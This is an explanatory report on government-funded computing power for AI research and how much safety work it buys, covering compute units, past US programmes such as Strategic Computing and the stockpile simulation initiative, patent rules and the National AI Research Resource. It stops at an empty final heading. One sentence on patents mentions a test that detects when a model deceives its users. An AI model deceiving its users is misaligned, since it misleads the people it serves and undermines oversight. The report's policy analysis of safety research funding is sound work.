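# Publicly funded compute for AI research and what it buys in safety

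## What public compute is and how its effect on safety can be judged

Public compute is computing power for AI that a government owns, rents or subsidises and allocates by rule rather than at market price. In AI, "compute" means processing power and the chips, software and data centres that provide it. Most users are academic researchers, but start-ups and public bodies are increasingly gaining access. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China all run such programmes.

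Governments were funding computing power before the AI industry existed. Defence money paid for many of the first American supercomputers, according to *Computing Commons*, a study by Davies and Vipra (2025) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. National laboratories used such machines to model the climate and simulate nuclear weapons. Most of these machines ran on general-purpose processors, whereas AI runs mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out very many simple calculations at once. When large language models arrived, governments therefore had a good deal of hardware that was poorly suited to them. Current public compute programmes are largely a response to this mismatch.

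Governments give several reasons for funding public compute, including scientific progress, help for domestic firms, less dependence on foreign suppliers, and safety. Davies and Vipra argue that without public compute, work in areas such as AI safety might be neglected because it does not fit commercial priorities. A programme's list of funded projects cannot confirm this prediction, because it does not show what would have happened without the money.

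### Why AI research needs computing power, and why universities have less

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means showing the network examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text, so a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text needs a hundred times the computing.

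AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, because they seldom know in advance which idea will work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes labour and compute as two inputs that each limit the usefulness of the other. One formula he uses makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, doubling the compute available to a fixed staff would raise their rate of progress by about 37%. The exponents are modelling assumptions about AI companies and may not apply to a university group, but a university group also needs compute to find out which of its ideas are right.

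Companies can pay for large-scale computing in a way that universities cannot. Chips, electricity, cooling and engineers are large fixed costs, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how they favour firms that can finance projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Better models then bring in customers, whose payments finance the next data centre, a source of funding that universities lack. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), governments and universities owned about 60% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025.

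The compute available to individual academic researchers is less well documented. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing (machines rented over the internet). The team recruited this small sample through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat channels, and Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, still rely on the survey two and a half years later. Access varied widely between institutions. One respondent expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 high-end chips, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

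Renting chips does not close the gap, because it costs more than owning them. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a machine with eight A100 chips (Nvidia's 2020 generation) at under $200,000, and the cost of reserving the same machine from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. If the chips run constantly, owning costs roughly $0.57 per chip-hour and renting roughly $1.85.

### Four ways a state supplies compute

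Some public compute runs on machines the state owns. A ministry or research council buys a supercomputer, places it in a national laboratory or university, and invites applications. Successful applicants get an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time for a set period. Ownership gives the state the most control over who uses the machine and on what terms, but if the state chooses the wrong hardware, it is stuck with it. The UK built its ARCHER2 supercomputer entirely on general-purpose processors, and some of the people Davies and Vipra interviewed now think that was the wrong choice because such processors are poorly suited to AI research.

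**Cloud credits** give researchers time on a company's machines, which the state buys or the company donates. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions, many of them in kind. Researchers can start using credits quickly, and credits suit short bursts of heavy use, but *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) warns that cloud capacity for leading-edge work tends to be prohibitively expensive for researchers. Donated credits pose a particular problem for safety work, because a group testing a company's models for dangerous behaviour may be using compute donated by that company.

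A compute voucher pays part of a user's bill at an approved data centre. Several Chinese cities cover 40–50% of the cost, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). The state doesn't have to choose hardware, and users can compare providers. But users must pay the rest of the bill, which is easier for a start-up with investors than for a safety project with no product to sell. The subsidy may also end up with the large cloud companies.

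A government can reserve part of a computer, or rent a block of chips, for its own public institute. The best-known case is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. Its staff can start work when a new model appears, without waiting for an application round, and can run tests too sensitive for a shared machine. But outside researchers can't use this capacity unless the institute lets them, and chips may sit idle between tests.

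Most programmes mix these forms. One may give time on a state-owned machine to one applicant and donated credits to the next, so it helps to check which form each award took.

### Units and how to convert them

Programmes make most allocations in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (introduced in 2022) that would supply the same computing power. The older A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so three A100s equal roughly one H100-equivalent.

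To compare an allocation with the size of a model, one needs the number of operations it can perform. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the standard conversion:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed achieved in real work. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The research group Epoch AI, in its guide *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%.

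A cluster of 1,000 H100s running for a year (8,760 hours) supplies 8.76 million GPU-hours. *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists the H100's peak as about 9.9×10^14 operations per second in the number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, each GPU performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, or about 1.4×10^18 per hour. The cluster's total for the year is about 1.3×10^25.

For comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Kaplan reports that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

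| Task | GPU-hours on H100s | Source of the task's size |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model of 1 billion parameters (4 chips, 8 days) | 768 | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Train a model of 6.9 billion parameters (8 chips, 32 days) | 6,144 | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations | about 7 million | Technology's Legal Edge |
| Run 1,000 chips for a year | 8.76 million | arithmetic above |
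| Reach 10^26 operations | about 70 million | Kaplan |

A 1,000-chip machine could therefore train about 1,400 of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in a year, or one model just above the EU threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations would take it eight years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

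GPU-hours don't account for how well the chips are connected or how skilled their users are. A thousand hours on chips with fast links between them can train a model that the same hours on separate machines cannot, and 41% of the researchers in the 2024 survey had no way to join several machines together on their institution's cluster. When Khandelwal and colleagues trained models with default settings, the runs reached around 17% of the chips' peak speed. Tuning made them more than four times faster on average. A programme that provides chips without engineers to help may therefore deliver less than half of the operations it advertises.

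### What counts as safety research

Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a network's internals how it reaches its outputs) and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers. It also includes robustness (reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs) and oversight (how people monitor and correct what models do).

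The amount of compute such work needs varies enormously. A doctoral student can take a small model with open weights (parameters that anyone may download) and look for the internal signals that accompany false statements. This often takes only one GPU and a few days.

Suppose a team wants to know whether removing texts about dangerous pathogens from a model's training data leaves it unable to help with those pathogens. The team can't find out from existing models, so it has to train new ones, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and repeat the runs to rule out chance. Training ten models of 6.9 billion parameters each would take about 61,000 GPU-hours on H100s, or 32 days on 80 H100s. On four A100s, which is closer to what an academic has, each model would take 170 days and the experiment more than four and a half years, so in practice nobody would start it.

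People disagree about where safety research ends, because much of it also makes models more capable. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) defines capability research as work that advances the frontier, and safety research as work that builds knowledge that reduces later hazard. Much research fits both definitions. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless. Better methods for that stage would serve either purpose.

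Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work through. Both papers propose limits on AI companies, which would have a strong incentive to relabel their research as safety. Applicants to a safety fund have the same incentive, but a funder that adopted such a strict rule would exclude much of alignment research, including work it most wants to fund.

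Funders would find it more usable to classify work by purpose and separately record capability spillover, the extent to which the work also makes models more capable. Classifying by purpose has its own weakness, since applicants state the purpose themselves. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) lists open questions for public funding that range from how to prevent hostile attacks to how and why models improve with scale. An answer to the scaling question would help people forecast a model's dangers, but it would help a company build a stronger model at least as much. Spillover also bears on whether to earmark a share of the machine for safety in advance. In Gan's economic model of an AI lab, little is lost by committing a fixed share of compute before anyone knows how well the safety methods work, unless the safety work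 also advances capability.

### Three questions to ask of a programme

The value of a programme lies in its additionality, meaning the work that would not exist without the public money. Taufer and colleagues describe the underlying principle as a division of labour in which government supports the organisations and problems that large technology companies cannot or will not address. Checking whether a programme does this requires knowing what it funded, what the same people would have done without it, and what private labs do anyway. These questions apply to the choice of topics and to openness as much as to safety.

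| | What was done? | What would have been done without the money? | What do private labs do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Priorities** | Topics of the funded projects | Topics the same researchers would have chosen with the chips they could get | Topics that companies study |
| **Openness** | Papers, code, data and weights released | Releases that a university or another funder would have required anyway | What companies publish and what they keep |
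| **Safety** | Safety results, and the GPU-hours behind them | Safety work the same people would have done on other machines | Safety work inside companies, and how much of it outsiders can see |

The first column is easy to fill from a programme's own records. The third is harder, though some figures exist. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of that month. The middle column causes most of the difficulty, as an invented example shows.

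Public compute can fund good safety research without increasing the amount that gets done. Suppose a ministry awards 61,000 GPU-hours to a university team for the data-filtering experiment. The team trains its ten models, finds that filtering works, and publishes the paper, code and weights. The ministry's annual report accurately records a successful safety project. But before the award, a charity had offered to rent the same chips for the team to run the same experiment. The team declined the offer once it received the public award, and the charity spent its money on something unrelated to AI. Without the programme, the same paper would have appeared in the same month.

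The verdict would change if the charity's support had been used differently. If the charity had given its money to a second safety group, the programme would have added that group's work, though the ministry's files would not show it. If the team had accepted both offers and used the charity's chips to build a better coding assistant, the programme's marginal effect would have been more capability research.

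The third question can change the answer again. Suppose there was no charity, but a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) had already run the experiment. If the lab kept the result secret, the university's paper is new to everyone else. If the lab published it, the paper is a replication, which is less valuable than a discovery but still useful because, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* stresses, outsiders need enough capacity to test companies' claims without depending on those companies.

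Nobody can observe what a funded team would have done without the funding. The closest approximation is what happened to applicants who scored just below the cut-off. If most of them carried out their safety projects anyway, on other chips and within a year or so, the programme is probably replacing other funding. If most dropped their projects or shrank them to fit the few GPUs they had, it is probably supporting safety work that would not otherwise have been done. This comparison requires records of rejected applications and someone to follow up with the applicants, and it is impossible where a programme has so few applicants that it rejects none.

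## What earlier public research programmes got for their money

Historians and economists have had time to examine what American agencies got for their earlier research spending. Three of the agencies' computing programmes resemble today's public compute, though they differed from one another, most of all in who needed the results. They were a military effort to develop artificial intelligence in the 1980s, a group of supercomputer centres for university scientists, and the simulation programme that replaced nuclear testing.

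### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the cost at about $1.0 billion over eleven years. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they had finished, and it never gave them full access to its files. Many of their documents came from the attics and basements of former staff.

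Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid, with money going into chips and research equipment at the bottom, then new computer designs, then AI software, and machine intelligence emerging at the top. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would pay only for products it could picture, so he added three. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, matches each to its intended user: a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. Kahn wanted to develop good components first and see which products they made possible, but Cooper expected work on the products to drive development of the components. DARPA never settled the disagreement. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long.

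Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence. Computer vision fell well short of what the Army's vehicle needed, and DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's associate. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, worked when engineers built them for one task but never became general-purpose tools. The Navy got two useful planning systems. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI under the initiative.

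Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. By late 1989 one system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. From 1988 the speech programme's manager, Charles Wayne, built a standard library of recorded speech. At annual meetings, DARPA gave each group samples to test its system on, so everyone could see which methods worked. The common test probably helped, although speech may have been an easier problem than vision.

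The programme's research infrastructure was the part most like public compute, and Roland and Shiman rank it among the programme's clearest successes. A service called MOSIS manufactured chips designed by university researchers, so that academics could test their ideas as industrial engineers did. MOSIS never became a viable business, and DARPA kept funding it as a public good.

DARPA also bought parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors, and placed them with researchers. The machines improved quickly, and in May 1991 an Intel model reached 8.6 billion operations per second, beating a record set only two months earlier. But most AI programs of the time worked step by step and were hard to divide among processors, so many researchers could not use their machines for the programme's original purpose.

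Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's computer-design work, increasingly pursued speed for its own sake, with a target of a trillion operations per second. By the early 1990s DARPA had folded the effort into a federal initiative on high-performance computing and no longer spoke of machine intelligence. Congress never demanded an explanation of what had happened to the original goal. Speed was easy to measure and rose every year, unlike machine intelligence. Managers of a compute programme for safety would face a similar temptation, because the GPU-hours they hand out are far easier to count than any reduction in risk.

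### The university supercomputer centres

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science in universities, had the simpler aim of getting its researchers time on the fastest computers, which they lacked. Larry Smarr, who founded one of the centres NSF later set up, estimated that about 100 academics used supercomputers before 1985, according to insideHPC's *Smarr on "the good, the bad, and the ugly"* (2009). NSF first bought time on other organisations' machines and gave more than 200 projects a total of about 5,000 hours. It then asked Congress for $20 million for 1985 to set up its own centres and received $41.46 million. It set up four centres that year and a fifth in 1986.

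*Report of the Task Force* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the first decade of NSF's supercomputer centres programme for the agency. From 1985 to 1994 the centres received about $860 million, including about $411 million through NSF's core agreements. Computer makers were the largest other contributors, mostly through discounts, equipment and staff. By the mid-1990s the centres had 7,000 to 8,000 users a year, who requested at least twice as much computer time as was available.

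About 8% of users received 80% of the computing time. Bement and colleagues approved of this because smaller jobs could run on cheaper local machines. The heaviest users also changed over time. Only 14 of the top 50 in 1995 had been in the top 50 in 1992.

One centre failed because of its hardware. NSF had encouraged the Princeton centre to adopt a new supercomputer from ETA, a company that then collapsed. Anderson reported at the time, in *NSF Supercomputer Program Looks Beyond Princeton Recall*, that NSF turned down the centre's request for $70 million over five years. The other four centres worked with different sets of suppliers, so one company's failure did not end the programme.

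The task force also examined whether the centres supported good science. It identified 320 leaders of large projects and compared the review scores of their NSF grant proposals with those of a random sample of NSF grants. The scores were similar, so the centres were evidently serving competent scientists, but the comparison doesn't show how much of their research would have happened without the programme.

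Computer time cost a researcher's own grant nothing, so critics at the time suspected that people used it where a workstation or another graduate student would have been better value. Bement and colleagues found little evidence for this and noted that virtually every user also had a powerful workstation.

The centres' most famous products were software that no scientist had applied for. Programmers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois wrote tools to make its machines easier to reach. One of them, Telnet, let researchers open the supercomputer in a window on their own computers; NCSA's *A Legacy of Innovation* dates it to 1986. NCSA later produced Mosaic, the browser that brought the World Wide Web to a wide public, and HTTPd, a program for sending web pages to browsers. Apache, which was developed from HTTPd, was the world's most popular web server by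 2014, according to Digitopoly's *How Much Apache?* (2014).

Economic statistics largely miss the Apache web server because it is free. In *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache*, Greenstein and Nagle (2014) examined a 1% sample of public web servers in the United States and valued the software at the price of comparable products. They estimated that $2 billion to $12 billion of software was missing from the national accounts. In his slides, *Digital Dark matter*, Greenstein argues that the return on Apache alone would justify the federal government's investment in internet research.

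That argument overstates what the original funding achieved. The estimate measures the value of using Apache, not how much more valuable it was than whatever people would have used instead. Mosaic and HTTPd also relied on web protocols from CERN, the European physics laboratory, and volunteers did most of the work that turned HTTPd into Apache. But even a small fraction of the estimate would be large compared with the cost of a few programmers, whom a funder paying only for chips and electricity would not have employed.

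### Simulating the nuclear stockpile

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Its laboratories had used computer models since the 1950s, but mainly to design tests, which then showed whether the weapons worked. Without tests, the government needed another way to make sure that ageing weapons were safe, secure and reliable (Sandia Lab News, 2024).

In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the weapons, set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative at its three weapons laboratories. One undated presentation, *DOE's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*, describes it as a $1 billion programme over five years. The planners worked backwards from the safety question:

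1. Without tests, the laboratories needed to simulate a whole weapon in three dimensions, from storage to target.
2. They set a ten-year goal of 100 trillion operations per second to show that such simulations were possible.
3. They ordered a series of machines to reach that speed, and paid companies to develop the networks and storage software that the machines required.

The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) records that in 1996 ASCI Red became the first computer to reach a trillion operations per second. Intel built it, drawing on parallel machines that DARPA had funded, so some of the benefit of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme went to another agency. A later machine reached the ASCI programme's goal of 100 trillion in 2005. *High-Performance Computing for National Security*, from the Los Alamos laboratory, states that the programme's purpose was to advance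 computing much faster than the commercial market would have done unaided. The programme also benefited other users by helping to pay for InfiniBand, which connects the processors in many supercomputers, and Lustre, a widely used system for storing their files.

The laboratories checked their models against records of past nuclear tests and against new experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Their simulations now inform an annual assessment of every weapon type. When engineers had to fit the B61-12 bomb to the F-35 fighter before the aircraft was available, they used simulations, and later flight tests agreed with the predictions. This evidence comes from the department's own anniversary history. It is also indirect evidence of how well the models predict a nuclear detonation, since no one has detonated a weapon to check them.

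The programme is the best precedent for buying computers to answer a safety question, but its safety work also had a kind of capability spillover. The department uses the same simulations to prevent accidental detonation and to make sure a weapon explodes when ordered. It now expects the simulations to help develop new kinds of weapon.

AI research differs from weapons simulation in what researchers knew at the start. Weapons scientists had well-established physics and decades of test data, so they could estimate how much computing a convincing simulation would need. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a network will behave after further training. They can estimate the compute needed for narrower experiments, such as the pathogen-filtering study described earlier, but nobody can calculate how many GPU-hours it would take to make advanced AI safe.

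### Who owns publicly funded results

Until 1980, the agency that funded research generally owned any resulting patents. Companies were reluctant to spend money developing an invention that the government might license to their competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act* (2012) concludes that firms without control over the results tend to do less related research.

In the Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980, Congress made technology transfer, the movement of results into use outside the laboratory, part of the job of federal laboratories. The larger ones had to open an office for it. The Bayh-Dole Act of the same year let universities, non-profit bodies and small firms keep the patents on inventions they made with federal money, but they had to report each invention and try to bring it into use. The government kept a free licence for its own purposes and "march-in" rights,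 which allow it to require the owner to license an invention to someone else if the owner leaves it undeveloped.

The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 allowed government-run laboratories to sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. A 1989 law extended this power to contractor-run laboratories, which include most of the Department of Energy's. Under these agreements, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay the company. The company can contribute money as well as staff.

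| Who makes the invention | Who normally owns it | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| A university, non-profit body or small firm with a federal grant | The grant holder | The government gets a free licence and march-in rights |
| A federal employee working alone | The government | The inventor gets a share of any royalties; firms can apply for a licence |
| Laboratory staff under a cooperative agreement | The laboratory, or the contractor that runs it | The partner company can choose a licence, which may be exclusive within an agreed field |
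| The company's staff under a cooperative agreement | The company | The government gets a free licence |

American universities received 390 patents in 1980 and more than 3,000 a year three decades later, according to Morriss and Meiners. Not all of this growth was due to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, because research budgets also rose and the courts allowed patents on more kinds of invention.

The laws assume that a company needs exclusive rights before it will pay to finish a product. This makes sense for a drug that needs years of trials, but it is a poor fit for much safety research. A test that detects when a model is deceiving its users does the most good if every developer and regulator can run it, and an exclusive licence would prevent that.

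### What the economic studies measured

Jaffe and Lerner (2001), in *Reinventing public R&D*, used case studies and patent records to study how the new rules affected the Department of Energy's laboratories. Before the 1980s the laboratories produced considerably fewer patents per research dollar than the average university, but they gradually caught up. To check whether they were just patenting weaker ideas, Jaffe and Lerner counted how often later patents cited the laboratories' patents. By that measure, the quality of the laboratories' patents held steady or rose, while that of university patents did not. *Public science and public innovation* (2011) attributes the increase in the laboratories' patenting to financial incentives and to the resources they put into technology transfer. Legal permission may therefore achieve little if nobody has the time or a reason to use it.

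Patents per dollar can rise even if public money adds nothing to what firms would have invented anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) estimates how many private patents resulted from funding by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund American medical research. NIH ranks each proposal against others before the same review committee, so a proposal of a given quality may win money from one committee but not from another. Some research areas therefore receive more than others partly by luck. The economists compared lucky and unlucky areas and found that an extra $10 million led to about 2.7 additional patents by private firms.

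*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compares small firms that narrowly won Department of Energy grants with those that narrowly lost. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%. Second-stage grants of about $1 million had no such effect. Howell concludes that the early grants worked because they paid for prototypes that firms could show to investors. A small allocation of compute might likewise let a safety team find out whether an idea deserves a large allocation.

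Funders also have to decide how closely to specify what they want. The US Air Force traditionally asked small firms for particular technologies, and from 2018 it also invited them to propose anything it might find useful. Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong compared winners and losers under both systems in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021). Firms that won open competitions became more likely to attract venture capital and to sell their technology to the military, while winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on either. The open competitions drew younger firms with less history of defence work, so part of the difference may come from who applied.

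The methods of these studies carry over to AI safety better than their measures of success do. A team that proves a popular safety technique doesn't work may never file a patent, attract an investor or win a contract, but still have done what the funder hoped for.

### Who is the customer for AI safety?

Even in the Air Force's open competitions, a firm with a useful idea had an obvious buyer. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) argues that defence, energy and space agencies ultimately invested in computing because their own missions depended on it. When the US Navy's research office lost interest in a costly computer called Whirlwind, the Air Force took over the project because it needed a machine fast enough to track Soviet bombers. An agency in that position knows what problem it wants solved, will find out if the solution fails, and is ready to use one that works.

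Having a customer does not guarantee a programme's success. The air-defence system that grew out of Whirlwind was almost obsolete by the time it was finished, though building it trained a generation of engineers. Strategic Computing had three military customers, but computer vision still did not work. Roland and Shiman conclude that managers can coordinate a project such as the Apollo spacecraft when the components exist or are within reach, but cannot schedule inventions in advance. The NSF centres, by contrast, did valuable work with no customer beyond the scientists who used them.

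AI safety research has several possible customers, but each needs only part of it. Frontier labs want models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them, and they can apply new methods directly. They have less reason to adopt a method that delays a release or mainly protects people who aren't their users. A defence ministry or health service could refuse to buy models that fail a safety test, much as the Air Force could reject equipment, but it would be buying for its own purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute needs better tests for dangerous capabilities and has the expertise to judge them, but it has no direct use for better training methods because it doesn't train frontier models. The public would gain the most from safety research but doesn't buy any.

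The case for public funding is stronger because the research has no full customer, but this also means no buyer will complain if the research turns out to be useless.

A government institute that tests for dangerous capabilities can act much as the weapons laboratories did, by stating the question, checking the answer and using the result. Nobody yet knows which alignment methods will work, and the record of Strategic Computing and the Air Force awards suggests that open calls suit such research better than detailed specifications. The funder would then have to arrange for independent researchers to test the methods, as DARPA did for speech recognition. It would also need a frontier lab willing to try the successful ones, because a university with a public allocation cannot change how companies train their models.

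## The United States: the National AI Research Resource and the energy laboratories

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American programme that gives academic researchers computing power for AI. The National Science Foundation runs it as a single point of access to public supercomputers, donated cloud credits, datasets and models from many organisations. The Department of Energy owns far larger machines and has its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission.

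### From a task force to an operations centre

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force to study whether a National AI Research Resource was feasible. The task force's twelve technical experts came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations, according to NSF. In January 2023 it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, most of it on computers, data and other resources for researchers.

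NSF began with a much smaller two-year pilot in January 2024. It kept the pilot going past the two years, and in September 2026 it announced a permanent NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, one of the university centres NSF set up in the 1980s, leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

The new centre will receive $35 million over five years, an average of $7 million a year. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offered one award of up to that amount for up to five years, and *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports an award of the full $35 million. NSF will review the centre's work after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

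The centre will use this money to run NAIRR's website, help users, coordinate the organisations that supply computers and gradually take over the pilot's other work. None of the money buys chips for researchers, and NSF will not pay the centre to do research or run competitions for new machines. Support staff can still add a lot of usable compute by helping researchers tune their training runs.

### What Congress has paid for

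The 2020 law authorised a study of NAIRR but did not establish the resource itself. In 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish it, according to MeriTalk. Without such a law, NAIRR depends on what Congress and NSF decide to give it each year.

Congress provided $30 million for NAIRR in fiscal 2026 (the year to September 2026), out of $8.75 billion for NSF, according to the University of Colorado. Six years at that rate would total $180 million, about 7% of what the task force proposed. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) records that Senate appropriators also wanted NSF to brief them on what the full plan would need.

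The White House wants NSF to spend less, including on AI. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would cut the agency's AI funding to $655 million, from $965 million in fiscal 2025. Its AI chapter supports moving NAIRR beyond the pilot but gives no dollar amount for doing so. These requests are a poor guide to what Congress will do. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NSF more than twice what the President had requested.

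The public contribution also exceeds the $30 million, because NSF had already paid for many of NAIRR's computers from other budgets. NSF's office for research computing spent $249 million in fiscal 2025 (NSF, 2026), not counting a large new supercomputing facility in Texas, which NSF pays for from its construction account.

### Public machines and donated credits

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first six public computing resources had the combined power of about 5,000 H100s. The Department of Energy's Summit supercomputer accounted for 87.5% of this, and the department planned to retire it that October. Most of the machines also had other users. CSET estimated that the compute allocated to AI projects would total about 3.2×10^24 operations even if the chips ran at full speed, roughly a third of what it takes to train one model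 at the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Without Summit, the original machines would have supplied only about 600 H100-equivalents. NSF has since added newer ones. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists federally supported machines with 1,360 H100-class chips and 872 A100s, or about 1,650 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about a thousand times as much at the end of 2025. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), by the grant-writing software company Granted, still gives NAIRR's capacity as 3.77 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second), which matches CSET's 2024 estimate that included Summit.

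Private partners have pledged money, computing time and access to their models. Nvidia promised $30 million of support, including $24 million of time on its cloud service, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. The cloud company Voltage Park offered a million hours on H100s, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That would be enough for about 16 experiments the size of the pathogen-filtering study described earlier.

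The AI companies pledged less. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change.

The public share of the NAIRR pilot is larger than the headline figures suggest. Those figures are $30 million of federal money and $80 million of private contributions, which would mean donors provide almost three-quarters of the total. The $30 million leaves out much of what the government had already spent on the machines. The $80 million may also overstate what the gifts cost the donors, because a company can value cloud credits at the price it charges customers.

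Donations can also stop. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Nvidia's donation had been the largest gift of computing time with a stated value. A year later, according to Granted, Nvidia was offering teams at least four of its DGX machines for a month or more. Four machines with eight chips each provide about 23,000 GPU-hours in a month.

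### How researchers apply

Applicants ask for computing time, and NAIRR does not pay for the research itself. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells them to have other funding for that. Researchers at American universities, non-profit organisations and public agencies can apply, as can small firms with federal grants. Most machines are open to users of any nationality who work in the United States. A full application goes through four steps:

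1. The team submits a proposal of up to three pages, with its scientific goal, a calculation of the compute it needs and the experience of its members.
2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal, in rounds that take place about once a month.
3. A committee with a representative from every supplier of computing matches successful proposals to machines. It may reduce the amount of time a team asked for.
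4. The team hears the result within three months of applying, gets access one to three weeks later and has up to a year to use its allocation.

Reviewers consider how well the project fits NAIRR's priorities, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether the project needs NAIRR's resources. The last criterion is the closest to a test of whether the work would go ahead without NAIRR's support, but a project that needs 50,000 GPU-hours may still be able to get them elsewhere. Applicants must list related grants, so reviewers could ask them directly about other sources of compute.

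Michael and Middelkoop show applicants how to justify a request. In one of their model answers, the applicant measures about 500 GPU-hours per training run and from that calculates a total of 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another kind of chip. In a weaker example, the applicant requests 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each but cites earlier experiments that used only 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours, and never explains the difference. Teams without measurements can request a start-up allocation for up to three months, and NAIRR reviews these requests within two weeks. Like the small energy grants Howell studied, these allocations let teams run a limited first test.

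Suppliers sit on the matching committee, so a company could learn that a team plans to look for dangerous behaviour in its models. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from private partners. This helps a team testing an open-weight model, which can run on a public computer, but a team testing a closed model needs access from the company that owns it and so can't keep its plans private this way.

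Successful teams must make their results public.

### What happened to the safety priority

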